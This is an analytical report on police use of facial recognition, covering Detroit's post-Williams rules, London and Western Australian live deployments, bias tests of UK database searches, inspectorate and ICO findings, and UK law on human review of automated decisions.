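### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets them out in full. Many of them address a specific failure in his case:

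| What happened to Williams | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| The witness had only watched the video | Witnesses at a line-up must have seen the suspect in person |
| Police put him in a line-up because of the search | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the person to the crime |
| Detectives told the witness about the match and stood nearby | The officer running the line-up must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the search |
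| Police sought a warrant on the strength of the match and the line-up | A match and a line-up together are never enough for an arrest or a warrant |
| A sergeant from the timekeeping office approved the request | Two commanding officers must approve it in writing |
| The request left out the weaknesses of the search | Police must attach a report with the original picture, any edits and anything that makes the result less reliable |

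The report must also give the number and dates of any other photographs of the person in the database. This requirement would have drawn attention to Williams's newer licence photograph. Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and the most serious home burglaries.

The most valuable of these rules is probably the one that requires independent evidence before a line-up. Another rule bans photographs found by facial recognition from line-ups, but it would not have helped Williams, because the software had matched his expired licence photograph and Bussa used his newer one in the line-up. A different picture of a lookalike will usually still look like the suspect. A second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off every match, but they judge the same resemblance as the first examiner.

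Detectives in units that use facial recognition had to complete training within a year. The training covers how poor-quality pictures affect results, and studies that found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. All officers also receive annual training on the facial recognition and line-up rules.

The department also had to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. The auditors had to record whether police had used a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor. The findings would be some of the best evidence of how often police act on a match alone. The department told BridgeDetroit in spring 2026 that the audit was complete, but did not immediately provide a summary.

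The clearest change is that Detroit police now rarely use the technology. They made 115 search requests in 2020, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the new rules, but the city's police board approved those at the end of May 2024, and the fall must have started earlier. BridgeDetroit's figures imply about 100 searches in 2023. At that rate, police would have made about 40 in the first five months of 2024, but they made only 28 in the whole year. The police chief had announced stricter procedures in August 2023, after Woodruff sued, so those procedures or the publicity may have contributed to the fall.

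Searches also produce fewer leads. About 60% of the 2020 requests led to a possible match, compared with one of the nine searches in 2025. If the true rate were still 60%, the chance of getting at most one match in nine searches would be less than 1%. Examiners may have become more careful, but the pictures or the cases may also have changed. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no searches that violated policy from January to mid-September 2025, but so few searches are weak evidence of compliance. The department has no figures on how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can calculate whether the rules have made a wrongful arrest less likely after a match.

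### What the known cases can show

Police usually reply that investigators, not the software, are at fault. Craig said the Williams arrest "had nothing to do with the technology", and his successor, James White, blamed the line-up for Woodruff's. The Michigan State Police say they depend on investigators to corroborate every lead. There is much truth in this, since ordinary police work could have cleared most of the people in these cases. But the software contributes by finding innocent people who look like the suspect. If investigators are to blame, it is also harder to argue that human review makes the software's mistakes harmless.

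Most searches don't lead to an arrest, and nearly all searches in the Scottish review and in Detroit in 2025 produced no lead. An arrest is much more likely once an analyst has reported a match. In New York, about three in four possible matches led to an arrest.

Nobody knows how many of the arrests that follow a match are wrongful. As of January 2025, the Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States, seven of them of Black people, and by spring 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 14. These are cases that reached a lawyer or a journalist. Police in 15 states had used facial recognition in more than 1,000 investigations over four years and routinely failed to tell defendants about it, according to the Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*. In Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026), two solicitors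 in Britain said they were working on other claims of wrongful arrest.

Some mistakes may also end in a conviction. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said people charged after a match and a line-up are often under heavy pressure to plead guilty, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

Obvious mistakes are probably overrepresented among the known cases, because a man who looks nothing like the suspect, or who can prove he was at work, has the best chance of clearing his name. These cases may therefore make police reviewers look more careless than they usually are, and leave out the close lookalikes who are hardest to reject. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family on the morning of the St. Louis attack, but he had no way to prove it when police came for him eight months later.

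## Live facial recognition since 2020: fewer false alerts and what review adds

The Metropolitan Police say that no false alert from live facial recognition in London led to an arrest between September 2024 and September 2025. The system raised ten false alerts that year, from more than three million faces. In the six trial deployments that the Essex researchers watched in 2018 and 2019, at least 14 alerts were false. The force prefers to measure false alerts as a share of faces scanned, and by that measure the rate has fallen from about one in 1,000 to one in 300,000.

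Officers' review explains little of the fall in false alerts, because the figures include every false alert, whether or not an officer catches it. Most of the improvement now comes from the software, before anyone compares two pictures.

### Who decides on a stop

The Metropolitan Police moved from trials to routine use in January 2020, with a newer NEC algorithm. Later that year, in Ed Bridges's case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on London's current policy, describes much more detailed rules. Since September 2024, the Metropolitan Police may use the cameras only in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and infrastructure, or where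 specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be.

In the trials, operators in a van were supposed to decide whether a match was good enough and then radio officers on the street. Under the current policy, a specially trained engagement officer looks at the two images and decides whether the match is "viable" and, if so, whether to act on it. The operator checks that the system is working and supports the engagement officer.

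This should end the confusion at Romford, where officers in the van and on the street judged the same alert separately. An engagement officer standing near the cameras can also compare the photograph with the person's face. But nobody else has to agree before a stop, and "viable" sounds like a lower standard than the balance of probability, so an officer could call a match viable while thinking it was probably wrong.

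The threshold has risen too. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a minimum of 0.6 and a usual setting of 0.64. The trials used 0.55, but the software scored faces on a different scale then.

### The laboratory tests of 2023

The force justifies these settings with tests by the National Physical Laboratory. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used data from 2022, when about 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds walked past live cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the NEC software recognised 89% of them. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000, because there were fewer people a passer-by could be mistaken for.

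At thresholds of 0.6 and above, the differences in false alerts between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. Below that, the software wrongly matched Black volunteers more often than others. The Metropolitan Police cite the study as showing that, at the thresholds they use, the system is "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender". The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* says only that the algorithm has settings at which the differences are not significant.

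Fussey objected in 2025 that the study had produced too few false matches at those settings to support the force's claim. Suppose, for illustration, that software wrongly matches people from one group twice as often as people from another, and that a test with equal numbers from each produces six false matches. The difference would be statistically significant only if all six came from the same group. That would happen about 9% of the time, so the test would usually miss the bias.

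The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged on the street in 2024–25 were Black. This gives some reason for concern, because even if half of everyone who passed the cameras had been Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance only about one time in 18. The software may not be the only reason, though. A false alert happens when someone resembles a person on the watchlist, so a list with many young Black men on it will tend to produce false alerts on other young Black men, even if the algorithm handles all faces equally well.

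The laboratory tested the software but not the officers who review its alerts, so the study can't show whether officers reduce or increase any such difference.

### Why Essex stopped

Essex Police used different software, made by Corsight. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported 61 alerts from 383,356 match attempts up to early 2025, one of which was incorrect. The force later paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory reported on its test of Apollo 4, a version of the Corsight software, using the images collected for the NEC study.

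The deployment figures would have given little warning of a difference between groups, because one false alert can't show whether errors fall more heavily on one group, and the figures leave out everyone the software failed to recognise. Suppose the software recognises 90% of the wanted people from one group and 60% from another. Police will then stop a larger share of the wanted people from the first group, even if every alert is correct. An officer reviewing those alerts would be right to accept them all, and would not see the people the software missed.

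Sussex Police have described their system as "100 percent" accurate because none of its 61 alerts in three months was false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system with London's rate of about one false alert in 200 would also produce 61 correct alerts in a row roughly three times in four. The Sussex result is good, but it doesn't show that the system is better than London's, or how many wanted people it missed.

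### Which false alerts led to a stop

Forces would have to report how many false alerts officers rejected and how many led to a stop to show what officers' review adds. Few of the headline figures are broken down this way.

| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Stopped after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 6 |
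| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Unclear | 1 | Unclear |
| British Transport Police, London, 2026 | Over 500,000 | Unclear | 1 | Unclear |
| Essex, to early 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | Unclear |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | 7,512 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 9 |

The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers in London spoke briefly to six of the ten people and did not stop the other four. In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts "last year". That period probably overlaps with the earlier one, so the two figures can't be added together. The force said only that none of the 12 had led to an arrest.

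In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture instead of using a van. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes plans to extend the method to the West End and Soho. Staff watch the system remotely while officers wait in the street. The operator can no longer look out of the van for the person, so the officers have to do more of the checking. According to Statewatch, the force has not released the full evaluation of the pilot and said its next annual report, due around October 2026, would cover the project.

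The British Transport Police trial had about the same false alert rate per face as Croydon, but it did not lead directly to any arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The trial produced one false alert, which may have been a large share of the total if there were few correct alerts.

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a Home Office table for the ferry port at Holyhead, has the clearest layout, with separate columns for incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions. The system raised only two alerts, both correct, so the table doesn't show whether review catches incorrect ones.

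### How often London officers say no

London officers did not stop four of the people whom the software wrongly flagged. They may have rejected all four matches, but they may also have lost someone in the crowd or been busy with another alert. Review therefore prevented at most four wrong stops in a year, or 40% of those the software would otherwise have caused, compared with at most 53% in the trials.

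The same figures suggest that officers now reject almost no alerts. If the Metropolitan Police counted every rejected alert as false, as the College of Policing does, the ten false alerts would include every rejection. Officers stopped six of the people flagged in those ten alerts, so they would have rejected at most four of the 2,077 alerts, or about 0.2%, compared with 16 of 42 in the trials.

The drop in rejections is partly what should happen when the software improves, since officers who still rejected 38% of alerts would now be letting hundreds of wanted people walk away. But although the force repeated after its court victory that "every alert is reviewed by trained officers", that review very rarely changes the outcome.

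### The invented day with better software

In an updated version of the example from the start of this history, 100,000 people again walk past a camera in a day, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system finds 8. It now raises an average of 0.1 false alerts a day, or one every ten days, instead of 10 a day. The operator still rejects 60% of false alerts and 10% of true ones.

| | Right person | Wrong person | Share right |
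|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts before review | 8 | 0.1 | 98.8% |
| Alerts the operator rejects | 0.8 | 0.06 | 93% |
| Stops after review | 7.2 | 0.04 | 99.4% |

Over 100 such days, the operator prevents 6 wrong stops and lets 80 wanted people go. With the old software, she would have let the same 80 people go but prevented 600 wrong stops. Her review is now worthwhile only if a wrong stop does at least 13 times as much harm as letting a wanted person go.

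A false alert rate of 0.1 per 100,000 faces slightly overstates the software's accuracy. London's reported rate is about 0.3. At that rate, the officer would prevent 18 wrong stops in 100 days, still far fewer than the 80 people she misses.

Real officers probably do less harm than this, because they reject so few alerts. If London officers had rejected 10% of the correct matches, the force would have logged about 200 rejections in 2024–25. They may be rejecting only obvious mismatches, such as a difference in sex. A check like that rejects almost no correct matches, but it also misses close lookalikes, who probably make up most of the false alerts that still get past a high threshold.

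So the threshold now does most of the filtering. It also misses some wanted people, and these errors are easier to overlook than an officer's. When an officer rejects a correct match, the log still shows an alert, but a wanted person who scores 0.63 against a threshold of 0.64 leaves no record. Someone in the force still has to decide how many such people to miss to avoid one false alert, and that decision now matters more than anything an officer does when comparing the two pictures.

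### When doubt is not enough

People tend to miss errors they rarely see, as White and colleagues noted of identity checks. An officer who handled 50 alerts at London's 2024–25 rate would have about a one in five chance of seeing at least one false alert. According to Statewatch, the Home Office is paying for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50. Many officers who work with them will have little or no experience of false alerts.

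Accepting nearly every alert can be reasonable, however. In London's figures, correct alerts outnumbered false ones by about 207 to 1. Suppose the operator in the example concludes that a pair of pictures shows different people. She reaches that conclusion for 60% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones, so it is six times as likely if the alert is false. Her conclusion lowers the odds that the alert is correct from 207 to 1 to about 34 to 1, which is still a 97% chance.

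An officer should believe that an alert is more likely false than true only if she notices something at least 200 times as common in false alerts as in correct ones. A vague feeling that the noses differ is not strong enough evidence.

These odds are an average for one force, so an officer can't assume they apply at every location. They will be worse where few wanted people pass the cameras, where the watchlist photographs are old, or when a match barely reaches the threshold. An officer who has learned to trust every alert on a busy high street will trust alerts too much on a railway concourse where the system finds nobody.

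### Western Australia

According to its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), the Western Australia Police Force modelled its trial mainly on London's and planned to use the same NEC algorithm as the Metropolitan Police. Engagement officers again judged the alerts, after training in this task, privacy and bias.

The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the system raised 292 alerts in 100 deployments, 9 of them incorrect. Police made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and checked on the welfare of 10 people. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the 9 false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is 3.1%, about six times London's.

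The gap arises because the Australian system raised about twice as many false alerts per 100,000 faces as London's, and less than a third as many correct ones. The Australian force calls its threshold "conservative" but doesn't give the number on that page, so it is hard to tell whether a stricter setting would have helped.

At a press conference, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that all nine false alerts led to a conversation with an officer, but that nobody was arrested and nobody complained (Bot Mutiny, *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial*, 2026). On these figures, comparing the pictures prevented no wrong stops. Nine cases are too few to show that officers never catch an error, and the force may have called an alert incorrect only after speaking to the person. But if each alert appears only once in the results, only five have no listed outcome, so officers could have rejected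 at most five without recording it.

The force's description of the process helps to explain this. Officers consider how similar the images are, the similarity score and the conditions, and then speak to the person "to verify the alert". On that account, the conversation is part of the check. Blanch said officers had followed up alerts as they would a suspicion raised by a member of the public. Officers are also supposed to use the score, whereas trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore it. Using the score is sensible if it is informative, but it gives officers even less reason to disagree with the software.

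Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants to measure the error rate by how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. Convictions would give some information about the arrests, but a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. Better measures are the share of alerts that are false, for the system, and the share of those false alerts that lead to a wrong stop, for the officers.

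### Shaun Thompson's stop

If the real check takes place during the conversation, much depends on how officers conduct it. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the live system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Police suspected the brother of seriously injuring Thompson, and he was on bail at the time.

Brothers can look very alike, so the software's mistake was understandable and hard for officers to spot. Yet according to Holgate and Farbey's judgment, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list. They still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest, although by Computer Weekly's account he had already shown them several identity documents.

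The officers' doubts about his face may not have been strong enough to outweigh the alert. His documents were stronger evidence, because a wanted man is unlikely to carry several that belong to somebody else. Officers could have worried that he had borrowed them, but police presumably also had Thompson's name on file as the alleged victim, which would have explained both the resemblance and the documents. After an alert leads to a stop, the person seems to need much better evidence to end it than the police needed to begin it.

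Police did not arrest Thompson, so a force that counts only arrests after false alerts would record no harm in his case, though he told the court that the experience had left him angry and distressed.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch brought a legal challenge in May 2024. The Metropolitan Police had decided about three weeks after the stop to review their policy, and they published a new one that September. They also agreed to pay Thompson to settle the part of the claim about the policy in force when officers stopped him. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

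The court ruled for the police on 21 April 2026. It had to decide whether the policy was clear enough about why, where and for whom officers could use the cameras, or left them free to act arbitrarily. LBC reported that the judges found the policy gave people "an adequate indication of the circumstances in which LFR will be used". The claimants had not argued that using the cameras was disproportionate, and the judges declined to speculate about permanent systems such as the one in Croydon.

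Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. One was how well officers review alerts. The judgment describes the engagement officer's role in a few lines, which neither side disputed. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, said afterwards that the court had found the force's use of the technology "lawful and supported by strong safeguards". The judges did not rule on whether officers should have let Thompson go when he showed them his documents.

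## Inspections and audits of retrospective searches, 2025–2026

In December 2025 the Home Office published test results showing that searches of the Police National Database wrongly return people from some groups far more often than from others. It said trained staff protected investigations by checking every possible match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

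### The test of the national database

Police have been able to search the database by face since 2013. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs. Cognitec, a German company, supplies the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was available. A Cognitec manager told the site that the upgrades in between had significantly reduced bias.

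The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested how accurate version 5.5 was and whether it worked equally well for different groups. The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, and the method and images were similar to those in the laboratory's 2023 study of the NEC software. Version 5.5 nearly always found the right person when they were in the database, but how often it returned the wrong people differed between groups.

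Such a search has two settings, according to the National Physical Laboratory's (2025) report on rival software from Idemia. Police can limit the number of candidates, and they can set a similarity threshold that a face must reach to appear on the list. If the suspect isn't in the database, the correct result is an empty list. Only the threshold can produce that result, because a limit of ten candidates on its own would still return the ten closest lookalikes.

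A press report in the AI Incident Database gives the laboratory's false positive rates at a lower setting. These rates measure how often a search returns at least one candidate when the person isn't in the database being searched.

| Person searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false positive rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people, but searches for Black women account for nearly all of the difference. If half of the Black people in the test were women, searches for women produced about 96% of the false positives for Black people. A police force that searches mainly for men would see a smaller gap. If nine in ten of its Black suspects were men, its false positive rate for Black suspects would be about 1.4%, still about 34 times the rate for white suspects.

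These rates may differ from those in real searches. The Home Office gives no false positive rates for the setting police use, and says only that the software is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

### Why review doesn't even out the errors

After the test, police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of the manual checks. The Home Office says this was to "ensure the bias in the algorithm does not influence investigations". Careful reviewers can reduce the number of innocent people who come under suspicion. But if they are equally good at reviewing faces from every group, they reduce that number by the same proportion in each group, so the relative gap between groups remains.

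Suppose police run 1,000 searches for white suspects and 1,000 for Black women, and half of each group are in the database. The software finds 99% of the suspects who are in the database and has the false positive rates in the table above. When the software finds the right person, the analyst reports them 90% of the time. When a list contains only innocent people, she picks one 30% of the time, whatever their ethnicity.

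| | White suspects | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Lists that include the right person | 495 | 495 |
| Lists with only innocent people | 0.2 | 49.5 |
| Right person reported | 446 | 446 |
| Innocent person reported | 0.06 | 15 |
| Share of reported matches that are wrong | 0.01% | 3% |

The analyst has stopped 70% of the errors in both groups, but a search for a Black woman is still about 250 times as likely to put an innocent person under suspicion as a search in the other group. To remove that difference, she would have to pick someone from only one in 800 of the lists for Black women that contain only innocent people. An analyst that strict would probably reject most of the correct matches too.

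Real reviewers could also widen the gap. Most research has found that people are worse at matching faces of another ethnicity, although the Australian passport experiment found the reverse. Habit may also widen it. In the example, only about one in 2,500 lists for white suspects contains only innocent people, so an analyst who works mostly on those lists will learn that the right person is nearly always there. If she brings that expectation to searches for Black women, where one list in 11 contains only innocent people, she will accept too many matches.

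The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and planned to start operational testing in early 2026. It doesn't mention a higher threshold among its responses to the test.

Better software is the more promising remedy, because it can reduce the errors for one group without making the analyst stricter with everyone. But "no significant difference" can also mean that a test produced too few errors to reveal one, an objection Fussey raised to the laboratory's study of live facial recognition. New software can also still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites research on the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate was 358 times as high among women over 65 from West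 Africa as among men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. These groups are probably near the two extremes, so most differences would be smaller.

Ministers first heard about the database's bias in October 2024 and received the laboratory's final report in April 2025, according to the government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found out only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police about their use of data. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about 325,000 searches between October 2024 and late November 2025.

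### The inspectorate's report

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches and find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for forensic work in England and Wales, was to help. The inspectors' report, published on 11 November 2026, covers police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime.

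CaraComp, citing the inspectors, reports that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. POST gives 252,798 searches for 2024, so use grew by about 15%.

That 74% is surprisingly high. In laboratory tests, the software found almost everyone who was in the database and seldom listed anybody for those who weren't. If it did as well on real cases, roughly three-quarters of the people police searched for must have been in the database. If only 40% were, then 57% of the searches for people who weren't in it returned only innocent people. CCTV stills are usually worse than test photographs, and the police may use a more permissive setting than the one behind the published rates, so it is at least plausible that fewer people were in the database and many searches returned only innocent people.

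In either case, reviewers had about 216,000 lists to judge in a year, but the total doesn't show how many candidates they accepted. In the Scottish review, about 2% of searches led to a match or lead, though some of those were searches of child abuse images. At that rate, British police would have obtained about 5,900 leads and rejected everyone on 97% of the lists. If they had accepted a candidate as often as the South Wales unit did with its new algorithm, they would have reported a candidate from about 153,000 lists.

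The inspectors' main criticisms concern what happens after the search. According to Bot Mutiny, they found that some investigators treated matches as evidence, some looked for too little corroboration, and, in a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

The small number of cases found is only partly reassuring. If officers relied too heavily on the result in one of every thousand searches that returned a possible match, there would be more than 200 such cases a year. The inspectors could also have missed some, because when an investigator makes no further enquiries, the file contains little that could contradict the match.

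The finding about investigators also weakens the Home Office's answer to the bias, which relies on both the operator and the investigating officer. According to the Home Office, everyone with access to the database receives training, and police reminded these "trained users" of the safeguards after the test. An investigator who receives a name from an operator doesn't need access to the database, so the reminder may not have reached the people who most needed it.

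Reviewers also had to work with unsuitable search images. Bot Mutiny reports that some users submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. If there are several faces, the software may search for a bystander. The analyst could then correctly conclude that two photographs show the same person, but that person would be a witness or a passer-by. To catch this mistake, somebody has to check the original footage to see which face belongs to the suspect.

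The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, has written that the database holds "hundreds of thousands" of them, while Fraser Sampson, then his counterpart for England and Wales, said in 2023 that there were "probably several million", according to Computer Weekly. Deleting them would protect the people in them from false matches without depending on anyone's judgement, because the software can only return faces that are in the database. Alvi Choudhury's photograph, for example, was there only because he had earlier been wrongfully arrested.

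### What the inspectors want, and how police responded

Kathryn Stone, the inspector who spoke for the report, called for a clearer legal framework, stronger national standards and better oversight. The inspectors thought the present law made it hard for forces to know what safeguards the public needs. The government had promised an independent watchdog a week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

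National standards would help where forces have few rules of their own. Police Scotland had no specific policy on retrospective searches when the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reviewed its use of them. But England and Wales already have a rule that matches are only intelligence, and some investigators hadn't heard of it. A new standard would need to reach investigators too, perhaps as a warning on every result an operator sends out, with a space to record the corroborating evidence.

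Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately. He was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers treated matches as evidence. She also said police were failing to log their searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. CaraComp presents the failure to log searches as one of the inspectors' findings, but Bot Mutiny attributes the claim to Chaggar.

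### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Commissioner's office had already audited five forces and published an overview of the results in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the office found forces complied with data protection law better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. Keaney said the forces showed some good practice but still needed to make "significant improvements".

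One likely reason for the difference is that live deployments are planned. A senior officer has to authorise each one, the public can see the cameras, and the force counts the alerts afterwards. Retrospective searches take place at a desk, hundreds of times a day across the country, and people outside the investigation may never know about them. A force could easily document its live deployments thoroughly but keep very little paperwork on its retrospective searches.

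The audits made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. One of the main recommendations was clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology. A senior officer could spot a careless reviewer from regular figures on rejected candidates and disproved matches, but not from training completion records alone.

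Some forces presented their audits as an endorsement. Tim Morgan, a chief superintendent responsible for digital services in South Wales and Gwent, said that outside scrutiny had left the forces in a "stronger position than ever before" to show that their use of facial recognition was fair, according to Computer Weekly. A data protection audit can support part of that claim by establishing that a force has a lawful reason for its searches and keeps proper records. Finding out whether its analysts choose the right faces would require testing them.

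On 20 November 2026, nine days after the inspectors' report, the Commissioner published an audit of the Metropolitan Police. It contains 29 recommendations, including three urgent ones about retrospective searches. The five earlier audits averaged about 21, although they did not all cover the same uses of the technology.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* covers which people officers may search for, which collections of photographs they may use, and how the force should audit and report its searches, so the written rules are not the obvious weakness. Another of the force's documents says the searches let investigators concentrate on corroboration and follow-up, and don't remove the need for human judgement. The national guidance says something similar, but the inspectors found investigators who had not followed it.

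### Missing, unrecorded and poor checks

According to findings from November 2026, police in New York had run about 26,000 searches, and roughly 8,700 of them, a third, lacked the supervisor's check that the rules require.

When a check is missing from the logs, the supervisor may never have looked at the match, or she may have looked without recording it. A count based on logs can't separate these cases, so supervisors may have skipped fewer than 8,700 checks. If nobody looked, a mistake that a supervisor would have noticed could have gone straight to an investigator. If a supervisor did look, the suspect had the benefit of the check, but without a record neither an auditor nor a defence lawyer can find out what she compared or why she agreed.

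A supervisor may also glance at two faces, agree with the analyst and sign. The log then shows no fault, even though the check achieved almost nothing. The most similar problem the British inspectors found was that some investigators made further enquiries but not enough. Other investigators didn't know they had to make further enquiries, so they skipped the check altogether.

Poor checks can let through more wrong leads than missing checks. Suppose the New York searches produced 1,000 wrong leads, spread evenly among the checked and unchecked cases, and that supervisors notice 30% of the wrong leads they review. With a third of the checks missing, they would catch about 200. They would catch 300 if they checked every search, and 400 if they still checked only two-thirds but noticed 60% of the wrong leads they reviewed.

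Missing checks are much easier to fix. Software could withhold a name until a second person had entered a decision and a reason, which would deal with both skipped and unrecorded checks. But this might also encourage busy supervisors to click "agree" without reviewing the match properly, and the force's compliance figures would then improve even though its reviews had got worse.

An auditor could find poor checks by taking a random sample of accepted matches and asking a specialist to compare the original pictures again, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 3% of accepted matches were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time, and even a skilled examiner would miss some close lookalikes. The auditor would learn more by also following each case to its end and recording whether fingerprints, phone records or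 an alibi later cleared the person. Comparing those results by ethnicity and sex would also help answer the government's question about whether the bias had affected anyone.

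## Laws and court rulings that rely on human review

Britain's rules on facial recognition rely on a person checking a match before police act on it. A force that skips the check may therefore be breaking the law as well as its own policy. But the rules include very little about how well the person must do the check.

### Decisions without a human

Section 49 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* barred police from taking a "significant decision" based solely on automated processing, unless another law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affected them in another way.

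An arrest clearly meets this definition, but a stop may not, because officers often have no power to make a passer-by give their name. If only arrests count, a force would comply even if its officers accepted every alert without looking at the pictures, as long as they decided for themselves before arresting anyone. If stops count too, comparing the pictures is the main human involvement in a stop. The second reading gives more protection to people like Shaun Thompson, whom officers held for almost half an hour but did not arrest.

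On 5 February 2026, sections 50A to 50D of the same Act replaced section 49. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a guide to the old rule, describes a solely automated decision as one taken "without human intervention". The new wording looks stricter, because clicking "accept" without looking is a human intervention but hardly meaningful involvement.

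The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, but people have a right to learn about significant automated decisions, challenge them and ask for a human to step in. Decisions based on sensitive data, including facial biometrics, still need legal authority or the person's consent if no human is meaningfully involved.

Police can withhold the new safeguards for limited reasons, such as to protect national security or to avoid obstructing an inquiry. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For an arrest, a later review would be a poor substitute for checking first. Alvi Choudhury's interviewers apparently saw the mistake once they compared the pictures, but he was already in custody.

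### The Surveillance Camera Code

Under the Home Office's *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), in force since January 2022, facial recognition should "always involve human intervention before decisions are taken that affect an individual adversely". The 2013 version had the same wording, so the requirement is older than the first street trials.

This is broader than the data protection rule in one respect, because a needless stop can adversely affect someone even if it has no legal effect. The intervention also has to come before the officer approaches the person. If the officer hasn't compared the pictures by then, the conversation that follows can't be the required check on the decision to approach.

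But the Code is fairly weak. Police in England and Wales must take it into account and give clear reasons if they depart from it. A breach does not by itself make anyone liable, although a court can consider a force's failure to have regard to the Code. The Home Office also deliberately left out detailed competence requirements. Under the Code, training staff in the rules and relevant skills is good practice, but there is no minimum standard for comparing faces.

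The Code also lists duties for chief officers who use live facial recognition. They should publish their criteria for watchlists and deployments, delete the data of people who don't trigger an alert, set up an authorisation process and consider the algorithm's possible effects on protected groups. The list doesn't cover how officers should review an alert.

### When officers accept nearly every alert

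London officers accepted nearly every alert in 2024–25. Only ten of the 2,077 alerts were false, so a perfect reviewer would have accepted 99.5% of them, barely fewer than an officer who approved every alert without looking at the pictures.

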